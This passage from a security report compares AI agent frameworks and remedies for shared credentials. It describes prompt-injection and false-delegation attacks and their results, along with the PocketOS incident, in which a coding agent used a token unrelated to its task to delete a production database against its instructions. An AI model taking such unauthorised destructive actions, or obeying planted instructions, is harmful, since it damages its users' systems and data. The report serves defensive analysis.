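| Agent without file access passes an instruction to one that can create files | Created a file with the wrong name | Created the file | Created the file | Created the file |
| False delegation in a project summary, with no check between agents | Disclosed the secret | Disclosed the secret | Disclosed the secret | Disclosed the secret |
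| The same, with a check between agents | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| False claim of a reviewer's approval, with no check | Created the file | Created the file | Created the file | Created the file |
| The same, with a check | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In the false delegation attack, one agent reads a project summary that contains an attacker's instruction and passes the instruction to a second agent with more access, which carries it out. Separate tokens would not stop this attack in the release team, where the orchestrator might pass a stranger's instruction to the code writer. In the protected version, Lazer and colleagues added a step that checked whether the requesting agent had the right to delegate the action. If it did not, the step removed the action and the file's name from the message, and the second agent either lost the file-reading tool or was replaced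 by an agent that never had it.

The table lists all four frameworks as safe in an experiment with shell commands, but the attack failed for different reasons. LangChain's agent accepted the malicious instruction, and an approval step stopped the command before it ran. The other three agents ignored the instruction. LangChain's protection would have held even with a model more likely to follow such instructions, while the others' might not have. In another experiment, a planning agent without shell access passed a harmful command to an agent with shell access, and a filter for that type of command blocked it in all four frameworks.

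A successful check can also go out of date. All four frameworks let an agent read a private file through a link that had pointed to a harmless file when the program checked it. Credentials have a loosely similar problem, because a token granted at the start of a job reflects what someone thought acceptable at that time.

Lazer and colleagues avoid ranking the frameworks, and their study's design would not support a ranking. Much of the protection came from code they had to write separately for each framework. For example, all four frameworks blocked an attempt to reach a file outside the agent's folder, but the researchers tested only versions to which they had added a path check or a sandbox. The result shows that these measures work, but a new LangGraph project may not include them. For most of the attacks, they also report one verdict per framework without saying how many times they ran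 the test, so AutoGen might not refuse to read the secret file on another run.

The choice of model probably made the agents look weaker than current ones. gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024, and in Mellafe Zuvic's companion test it attempted the forbidden action every time. But in both studies, subtler planted text generally worked better. In the experiment with the secret file, cruder instructions, such as telling the model to ignore its previous orders, failed against all four frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic reports that Mistral Large's rate of attempting the forbidden action rose from 3 percent of trials to 46 percent when the text made the action look like part of the job. The pattern isn't universal, since a model in a Spanish-language test showed the opposite.

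### Credentials and tool calls compared

| Audit | Software | What it measures | Evidence | Auditors' interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantex | 30 projects | Credentials and agent identity | Known from two short summaries | Offers an authorization product |
| Dantuluri and Sundi | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, MCP | Delegated authority, including credentials | One test, two code inspections, one specification | Employer sells access control for agents |
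| Mellafe Zuvic | LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Stripe Agent Toolkit | Checks on values in tool calls | Source code, with tests of LangChain and LlamaIndex | Wrote a free tool that adds the check |
| Lazer and colleagues | LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, OpenClaw | Resistance to attacks, with and without added checks | Twelve experiments with one model | University researchers |

All four audits cover LangGraph, and their results for it are consistent. It runs the tools a developer supplies and doesn't check whether a call suits the task unless the developer adds a control. Dantuluri and Sundi describe their agreement with Mellafe Zuvic as mutual corroboration. That is reasonable for tool calls, where both examined the same step in LangGraph by different methods. But the agreement doesn't support Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings on token lifetimes, revocation or records, which Mellafe Zuvic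 didn't study.

Dantuluri and Sundi rate AutoGen 0.7.5 as open to the confused deputy attack, assuming that the attacker already controls the model's output. In Lazer and colleagues' experiment, the attacker had to persuade the model and failed, so the same version didn't use the secret-reading tool. The two findings can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Neither study covers AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework.

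The four audits provide less evidence about credentials than their number suggests. Lazer and colleagues state that they did not comprehensively evaluate authentication with credentials, and the attacker they assume doesn't start with a stolen one. They do observe that the names and ID numbers frameworks give agents don't prove who an agent is, which is consistent with the Grantex audit's finding that no project had cryptographic identities. The claim that child agents inherit full credentials rests on the Grantex audit and on the assumptions behind Dantuluri and Sundi's default runtime. Li and colleagues describe the same inheritance in coding agents and tested part of it.

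"Inherit" is also a slightly misleading word for what happens inside a framework. In the earlier sketch of the release team, all the functions use one GitHub client, so no agent hands the token to another. LangGraph's source code has no code that passes the credential on or narrows it.

### What a missing default proves

An audit of LangGraph's defaults would produce the same findings for any two companies using the same version, even if their agents had very different access. One company might give all its agents a classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope, while the other gives each agent a fine-grained token for one repository and has a person approve every code change. An attacker who misled an agent could do far more damage at the first company.

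The audits show what happens when developers keep a framework's defaults, but not how many developers do so. The surveys of organizations don't settle this either, because their figures depend too much on the question asked. Many teams probably keep the defaults because that takes less work, but code audits can't confirm it.

Finished products can also differ from the frameworks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic proposals and the commercial products. Therefore, neither a working design in a research paper nor a missing default in a library is evidence of what companies run.

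To measure deployed systems, a researcher would need to examine both the programs and the permissions of the tokens they use, since neither code nor a README shows what a token permits. GitHub is better placed to do this because it stores each token's permissions and receives every request that uses the token. It could compare what agents' tokens allow with what the agents do, at least when it can tell that an agent is making the request.

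## What happens when a shared credential leaks or is misused

Suppose the release team's issue reader asks for an issue that doesn't exist, and the GitHub server returns an error message that includes its token and ends up in a log an outsider can read. The issue reader needs only one of the 200 combinations of repository and action that the token permits, but the outsider can now use all 200, including changing code in 40 repositories. If the issue reader had used a separate token limited to reading issues in one repository, the outsider could have read only those issues. As in Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, the possible harm depends on what the credential permits, regardless of which agent leaks it.

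To stop the outsider, the developer has to revoke the token at GitHub, which then rejects requests from all four agents and any older script that used the same token. The orchestrator and the release poster barely need GitHub, but they can't prepare a release without summaries and fixes. A developer in the middle of a release may be tempted to wait until the evening, leaving the outsider with access until then.

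Shared tokens can also cause an outage without leaking. Many services delete a static token along with the user or service account that created it, which breaks every integration that relied on it, as Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*. If the developer left the company and an administrator closed their account, the whole release team could stop working.

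After revoking the token, the developer has to find out what the outsider did. Suppose GitHub's log shows 60 code changes since the leak, all under the developer's name. The code writer made 57 of them and the outsider made 3. To find those 3, the developer has to compare all 60 with the agents' own records, which works only if the records are complete. If the stolen token could only read issues, the developer would know immediately that the outsider hadn't changed any code.

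### A domain-name token that could delete a database

In April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses.

The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion on social media (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment (a separate copy of a system for testing) when it ran into a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove domain names, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held the production data, which took nine seconds.

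The next day, a Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data. It later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The established harm is therefore a serious interruption without permanent data loss.

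Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that developers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the form for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

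Those narrower tokens might not have helped. They are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on which actions they permit. If the domain names belonged to the live service, a token for managing them had to work in the production environment, where it could presumably still delete the volume. PocketOS needed a token that permitted only changes to domain names. A token that expired soon after the domain work would also have prevented the deletion, because it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

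Besides the broad token, another cause was that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. The API treated the agent's request like one from a person's command-line tool or an automated build, because all of them present the same kind of token. Railway has since added the delay to the API, a change that would have protected PocketOS even from an agent with full access.

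### Tokens stolen from companies that run agents

A company that offers an agent to many customers usually holds tokens for all of them. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, connects to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google report that someone used stolen Drift tokens in August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many of these accounts over at least ten days. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure doesn't show how many tokens were stolen or how many organizations lost data.

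The thief then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A token for sales records could therefore expose credentials for systems unrelated to Drift.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This disconnected every customer who used Drift with Salesforce, including any whose data the thief had never touched. Google later disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace, its email and document service for companies, after finding that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email feature.

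Larsen and colleagues advised customers to trace the theft by looking for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account through which Drift acted. The thief's requests could appear under the same account as Drift's ordinary work, so the investigators also published network addresses and software names associated with the attack. A thief who imitated Drift's software more closely would have been harder to detect.

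Narrower tokens would not have prevented the theft from Salesloft, but they could have reduced what the thief got. The email tokens, for example, worked only for Google accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and the thief read email in very few accounts. In Salesforce, the thief queried customer accounts, users, support cases and sales opportunities. Larsen and colleagues don't say how much of this data Drift needed.

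Short-lived access tokens alone would probably have made little difference. The Hacker News reports that the thief also took refresh tokens, which applications use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

A similar theft occurred in 2026 at Context AI, which offered an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. The company found an intruder in its cloud systems in March. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), published in April, says that the intruder probably took some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

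According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. From there, the intruder reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel's systems could decrypt these variables to readable text, unlike those that customers had marked as sensitive. Vercel says the breach affected a limited subset of customers, plus a small number of accounts that it found later, but doesn't give a total.

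This is probably the case where a narrower grant would have helped most. A token that let an agent edit only selected documents would probably not have let the intruder take over the employee's account. The effect of a shorter token lifetime is harder to judge, because neither company gives the date the intruder used the token.

Vercel also warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not disable a copied key, so they had to replace the keys first.

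### Moltbook's 1.5 million keys

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives each agent an API key for posting when it registers. On January 31, 2026, the security company Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, which held 1.5 million of these keys. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, each key let its holder take over one agent's account, including posting and sending messages as that agent.

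The exposure was smaller than it sounds, because only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a simple script. It finished fixing the database a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz showed what an attacker could have done but doesn't report that anyone stole or misused the keys.

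This exposure happened because Moltbook had left out the database rules that decide which records each visitor may see. Passing credentials on in full did not cause it. The keys were already fairly narrow, since each worked for one account on one website, and the database would have exposed even narrower keys. Replacing the keys every hour would not have helped while the database stayed open, because an attacker could have read each new set. An attacker could also change existing posts without any agent's key.

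In private messages, agents had also sent one another credentials for outside services, including OpenAI keys in plain text and in a working format. Fortune (2026) also reports that the exposed messages contained such keys. Wiz doesn't say how many there were. A thief with one of them could have used an account that had no connection to Moltbook. A low spending limit or an expiry date wouldn't have stopped the database from exposing the messages, but it would have made a key worth less to a thief.

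### What exposed OpenClaw agents held

Many of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, which users often connect to their email, calendar, files and chat services. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found that some users had put OpenClaw's control panel on the internet without proper protection. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that outsiders could read every credential the agent used and could take data through the agent's existing connections in a way that looked like normal traffic. A quick search turned up hundreds of exposed servers.

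Other reports gave much larger numbers. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* counted 40,214 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in early February, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* cites another company's count of more than 21,000 on January 31. But a reachable installation may still require a password, so these figures are not counts of leaked credentials. SecurityScorecard's numbers are also inconsistent, because it links 53,300 exposed installations to earlier breaches, more than the 40,214 it found in total.

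Kirk (2026) argues in *Agents run amok* that the web faults at Moltbook and OpenClaw matter less than the wide access people give their agents. Kirk works for Okta, which sells products for controlling such access, but the argument is persuasive for OpenClaw. The same fault would have exposed only appointments if the agent could just read a calendar, while an agent connected to everything could expose most of its owner's digital life. A personal assistant needs many permissions to be useful, so its combined access can't be very narrow, but its individual parts can have less access.

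OpenClaw users install "skills", add-ons that teach the agent particular tasks. OpenClaw kept its keys in one file that every skill could read. By February 2026, researchers had found more than 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of OpenClaw's public registry, and most of them targeted that file. These figures come from Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, which promotes the company's own replacement for the file. Auth0 says the skills stole real credentials but doesn't say how many.

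Here, full access made the harm much worse. A malicious calendar skill in OpenClaw could take the user's GitHub key, which a calendar doesn't need. A separate token for each skill would have limited the attacker to the calendar token, if OpenClaw had also stopped skills from reading each other's files. Expiry dates would also have helped, because some keys that users had deleted remained in backup files.

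### Four kinds of failure

Five other incidents are the basis for a general classification by Ganesan, who proposes four classes of failure:

- **F1, ambient bearer secrets.** The agent, its subprocesses and other code on the machine can read the credentials, which work from anywhere.
- **F2, in-agent controls.** Safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to restrain, so content that misleads the agent can also defeat the safeguards.
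- **F3, over-broad scope.** Credentials permit far more than the task requires and last far longer.
- **F4, missing attribution.** The service can't distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it.

Three of the five incidents involve tokens like the release team's. Ganesan describes what happened in each, and we can infer the likely effects of better tokens from those descriptions.

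| Incident | What happened | Likely effect of narrower scope | Likely effect of a shorter lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub tool server, 2025 | A malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones | Would have prevented it, if the token had covered only the public repository | None, because the agent misused the token during its normal work |
| Nx packages, 2025 | Malicious versions of a software package took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Same number stolen, with less harm from each | Fewer would still have worked when the thieves tried them |
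| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | A self-spreading program stole tokens and used them to publish itself in its victims' packages | Would have slowed it, if everyday tokens could not publish packages | Fewer usable tokens on each machine, but little protection for one in use |

The Nx case is the clearest example of a leak that passing full credentials downstream did not cause. The malicious packages ran on developers' own machines and used AI tools installed there to search for secrets. They would have collected tokens with narrow permissions just as easily.

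PocketOS fits all four classes, though it isn't among the five. The agent could read a token meant for something else (F1). Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but nothing outside the agent enforced those instructions (F2). The token permitted far more than managing domain names (F3), and Railway's API treated the agent like any other caller (F4).

Ganesan chose incidents that illustrate different mechanisms, so they can't show which kind of failure is most common. The classification also has no separate class for the difficulty of withdrawing a shared credential, which was a large part of the disruption in the Drift case.

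## What the available remedies fix and what they leave

A remedy for a shared credential can hide the secret from the agent, limit what the secret permits, shorten how long it works, or show which agent used it. The easiest remedies only hide the secret. The others require more work from the developer and sometimes changes to the company's login system or the downstream service.

### Fetching the key from a vault

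Skverer released a free program, MCP Secret Wrapper, alongside the study of tool servers. To use it with GitHub's server, the developer moves the GitHub token from the configuration file to AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's encrypted store, and sets the host application to start the wrapper instead of the server. The wrapper fetches the token, puts it in an environment variable and starts the server, which needs no changes.

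Backup software then can't copy the token from a plain-text file, and the developer can't publish that file by accident. But on Linux, another process under the developer's account can normally read the server's environment, so Skverer's claim that the wrapper leaves no exposed secrets on the machine is too strong. The wrapper also needs permission to read the vault, and any program that can use the same permission can fetch the token itself.

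Skverer concedes that the wrapper does nothing about secrets that are too broad or last too long. A company can set its vault to replace secrets automatically, but a running server would keep the old secret until someone restarted it. Automatic replacement also requires a service that lets programs create keys, and GitHub doesn't let them create personal access tokens.

### A proxy that adds the key to outgoing requests

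A credential proxy keeps the token out of the agent's environment altogether, as Claude Code's `mask` mode does. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for Docker Sandboxes, which are isolated environments for coding agents. If the release team's code writer ran in a sandbox, it would open a pull request like this:

1. The developer stores the GitHub token outside the sandbox, in the operating system's credential store.
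2. Inside the sandbox, the code writer finds only a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
3. The code writer runs `gh`, and the request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy recognizes GitHub's address, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub's response returns through the proxy.

The proxy has to decrypt the request to change it. Infisical explains in *Agent Vault*, its announcement of a free proxy of this kind, that the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the service's, and that the developer has to make the agent's environment trust it. The agent's programs get the proxy's address from an environment variable, which the agent could delete, so Infisical also tells operators to block all other outgoing traffic. A request that skipped the proxy would carry no GitHub token, but it could still send private code to a stranger.

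Proxies seem to hide keys well. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes 16 checks that Corvic researchers ran on their company's own vault in September 2026, all of which it passed. A program in the sandbox could request its account details from GitHub without holding a token. The researchers found no token in the program's environment variables, in 12 common locations for credential files, or in replies from three services that repeat whatever they receive. They acknowledge that the test was small, and they didn't try redirects or other ways of tricking the proxy. A second connection, to an economic data service, leaked nothing but didn't work, because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request.

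Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a similar feature, still in beta, for Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents. Placeholders don't work for a program that signs requests with its key, as Amazon's tools do, because signing with the placeholder produces an invalid signature. They also don't protect a temporary token that a program receives in exchange for its key, because the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

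### What an agent can still do through a proxy

An agent can use a token without seeing it if a proxy adds the token to the agent's requests. Suppose a malicious bug report leads the issue reader to request a change to a file in the company's payroll repository. The proxy recognizes `api.github.com`, adds the token and forwards the request, and GitHub makes the change. A list of approved addresses wouldn't block this request, because all 40 repositories share that address. The issue reader can still use all 200 combinations of repository and action.

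Corvic's researchers reach the same conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The score for an agent finding a credential in its environment fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The researchers judged these scores rather than measuring them, but Corvic has little reason to understate the vault's benefits.

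The deletion of PocketOS's database shows the same limit. Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, promotes a proxy that would have left no usable Railway token for the agent to find, but treats the token's excessive scope as a separate problem. If PocketOS had given the agent access to Railway through a proxy to manage domain names, the agent could still have deleted the database.

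Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a reason for relying on a proxy more than on narrow tokens. In an early version of the service, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens but objected that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, while Claude keeps getting more capable. That is a good reason to keep tokens out of reach but a weaker reason not to narrow them, because a capable model can also find unexpected uses for whatever a proxy lets through. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment warns developers to take care when an agent has permissive credentials for an allowed domain.

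To narrow access, the proxy has to check the request as well as its destination. A rule for the issue reader could permit only `GET /repos/company/release-repo/issues`, which would reduce the 200 combinations to 1. Such rules can be difficult to write. Many `gh` commands use GitHub's second API, which receives every kind of operation at a single address, `/graphql`, so the proxy would also have to interpret the body of each request.

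Simpler checks achieve less. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which a proxy beside each agent limits the rate, destination and size of that agent's requests. Those limits would slow someone copying thousands of patient records, but they don't distinguish reading an issue from changing a file.

The proxy also has to identify which agent sent each request. Infisical can give each agent its own token for the proxy, but rules for individual requests were only planned when the product launched. The agent's token is part of the proxy's address, so it sits in an environment variable that subprocesses inherit. A stolen proxy token works only at the proxy, which makes it less dangerous than a stolen GitHub token.

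### A separate key or account for each agent

The developer can narrow access without new software by creating a fine-grained GitHub token for each agent that needs one. The issue reader's token would permit only one combination of repository and permission, but it would stay valid until the expiry date the developer chose, and an agent with a shell could still read it.

Separate tokens don't necessarily identify the agents. If the developer creates both tokens, GitHub still attributes every action to the developer. For GitHub's records to show which agent acted, the company needs a separate account or GitHub App for each agent.

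Separate tokens work well with a proxy. In Docker Sandboxes, a stored secret is available to every sandbox by default, but the developer can restrict it to one with the `--sandbox` option. The issue reader and the code writer could run in separate sandboxes with different GitHub tokens, and neither agent could read its own token. This is probably the best choice for a small team, because it hides the tokens from the agents, limits what each token can do, and requires no changes from GitHub.

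This separation is harder in some products than in others. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, vault credentials apply to every agent in a multi-agent session. An agent uses a tool server's credential if its definition lists that server, so the developer could leave GitHub's server out of the release poster's definition. But the issue reader and the code writer would both need it, and a vault holds only one active credential for each server address. OpenAI lets a developer attach several credentials for the same server and choose one in the tool's settings. The developer could run the issue reader in one session with a read-only token and the code writer in another with a broader one.

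### Short-lived tokens from a token vault or identity provider

A token vault stores a user's long-lived refresh token and supplies access tokens that expire. With Auth0's Token Vault, an OpenClaw user approves each service once in a browser, and the agent then runs commands such as `auth0-tv github issues` instead of reading a key from a file. Auth0's command-line program also restricts where it sends each token, so it won't send a GitHub token to an unknown website.

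This separates services from one another, so a stolen calendar token wouldn't work at GitHub, and revoking GitHub access would leave the calendar connected. Auth0 also says that each skill gets only the access it needs, but nothing in its sample commands identifies the skill, so a malicious calendar skill could presumably run the GitHub command too. Limits within a service, such as access to one folder, require a separate Auth0 product.

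The identity provider, the system employees use to log in, usually can't issue a token that GitHub will accept. Posta (2026) says the same of Slack, Salesforce and Jira in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*. Posta describes a proxy called Agentgateway, whose commercial version Posta's company sells. To get around this problem, the proxy rejects an agent's first request to GitHub and returns a link that the developer opens to approve access. It then stores the resulting token and adds it to later requests. Because it stores each token by user and service, but not by agent, all four release agents would share the developer's GitHub token.

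The gateway's database would then hold every employee's tokens, making it an attractive target. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, cites an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. In March 2026, attackers planted a credential stealer in LiteLLM's software and took an estimated 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials. The stealer took whatever it found on any machine that ran the affected versions, so not all of the credentials came from LiteLLM's own store.

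Hartman recommends giving agents short-lived tokens wherever a service can issue them and using a proxy only where it can't. Posta thinks most companies should do the reverse, because a thief can use a short-lived token until it expires. Tying the token to a cryptographic key would prevent this, but GitHub's personal access tokens and most other companies' tokens lack this protection. The release team could use both remedies by having a proxy obtain one-hour tokens from a GitHub App, limited to one repository, and add them to the agents' requests.

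Identity providers have made more progress with MCP. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an official extension to the protocol. An employee logs in as usual, and the host application asks the company's identity provider for access to a tool server. If the administrator's policy allows it, the provider issues a signed statement, which the server's authorization system exchanges for a token of its own. Administrators can grant and revoke access in one place, and employees no longer have to approve every connection.

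The extension controls which employees and applications can use a server. It doesn't separate subagents within one application or narrow the credential that the server uses with the service behind it. Descope, which sells an implementation, also recommends that servers keep their own model keys in a vault.

### A broker that issues a narrower token at each handover

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker that narrows authority whenever one agent passes work to another. It consists of about 160 lines of Python. In the release team, it would work like this:

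1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker with a cryptographic certificate.
2. The orchestrator, which holds a token that traces back to the developer's login, asks the broker for one that permits only reading issues in the release repository.
3. The broker issues a short-lived token tied to the issue reader's identity, so no other agent can use it or pass it on.
4. The issue reader sends every request through the broker, which checks the token and its limits without consulting a model, and records the chain of agents behind the request.
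5. If the developer revokes the orchestrator's token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a token took about 5.4. A model typically takes hundreds of thousands of microseconds to respond, so the delay hardly matters. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

In the 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 with a shared token. The 1.5 is the average number of actions each simulated task required, because the broker permitted exactly those actions.

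The simulation assumes that someone has already chosen the correct scope for each task. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) tries to automate that choice. Its system compares a user's request with descriptions of the available permissions and selects the closest matches before any agent starts work. It selected everything a request needed about 90 percent of the time, even from a catalog of more than 3,100 API operations, and removed 99.5 percent of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with the user's full access. But about one request in ten would lack a permission it needed, and a developer whose agent stalled that often would be tempted to go back to the broad token.

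The simulation also assumes that agents can reach the service only through the broker. GitHub wouldn't recognize the broker's tokens, so the broker would have to hold an ordinary GitHub credential that covered every agent's work. If the developer left the old token in an environment variable, an agent with a shell could use it to call GitHub directly. Someone would also have to translate each real request into the simple tool and resource pairs that the broker checks.

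The certificates need protection too. In one test, an attacker who could present another agent's certificate was able to use that agent's stolen token. If all four agents ran under the developer's account on one laptop, their certificates could be as easy to steal as the GitHub token is now.

Even a perfect scope doesn't prevent misuse within it. For example, a malicious bug report could lead the code writer to add a security flaw to the release repository. To address this problem, *AGENTCAP* (2026) presents a research design that checks every tool call and considers where the values in the call came from. That could help the broker's rules distinguish a change the developer requested from one a stranger suggested.

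### The remedies applied to the release team

The table applies the four questions to the release team, using the 200 combinations of repository and action that its GitHub token permits.

| Remedy | Can agents with a shell read the GitHub token? | Combinations open to a misled issue reader | How long a stolen GitHub token works | Who the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one shared classic token) | Yes | 200 | Until its expiry date, if any, or until someone revokes it | The developer |
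| Vault at start-up (Skverer) | Often, from the server's environment | 200 | The same | The developer |
| Proxy that only adds the token | No | 200 | The same, but a thief has to get it from the proxy | The developer |
| Proxy that also checks each agent's requests | No | 1 | The same | At GitHub, the developer; at the proxy, the agent |
| Separate fine-grained tokens | Yes | 1 | Until the date the developer chose, if any | The developer, or the agent if it has its own account |
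| Short-lived GitHub App tokens, one for each job | Yes, unless a proxy adds them | 1 | 1 hour | The app, which may serve several agents |
| Broker in front of GitHub (Dantuluri and Sundi) | No, if the broker holds it | 1 | Depends on the credential the broker holds | At GitHub, the broker's account; at the broker, the agent |

Even with these remedies, a leaked token still has to be revoked at GitHub. OpenAI warns that deleting a credential from its vault doesn't revoke the original token with the provider or stop a running session. When a token is replaced, Anthropic's vault updates running sessions, while OpenAI's requires a new session if the token is in an environment variable.

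### What companies had shipped by late 2026

Credential proxies are the most widely adopted remedy among companies. Docker, Anthropic and OpenAI have them, and Cloudflare offers one for its sandboxes. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes its own in *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*. That proxy is part of LangChain's hosted sandboxes, so a developer who only installs the LangGraph library doesn't get it.

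Among identity companies, Auth0 sells its token vault and Descope supports Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which Atlassian has put into production. Progress has been slower on tokens whose permissions agents can narrow themselves. Kolhe wrote in March that no major identity provider natively supported macaroons or Biscuit (*Control the Chain, Secure the System*, 2026). Kolhe works for Okta, one of the largest providers, so had little reason to understate the industry's support.

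A broker that narrows authority at every handover is still mostly a research project. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected theirs to LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, or tested it with a live model. They say that LLM Shield, their employer's product, follows the same principles, but it limits agents through roles and access policies rather than the narrowing tokens they tested, so their results don't show how well the product works.
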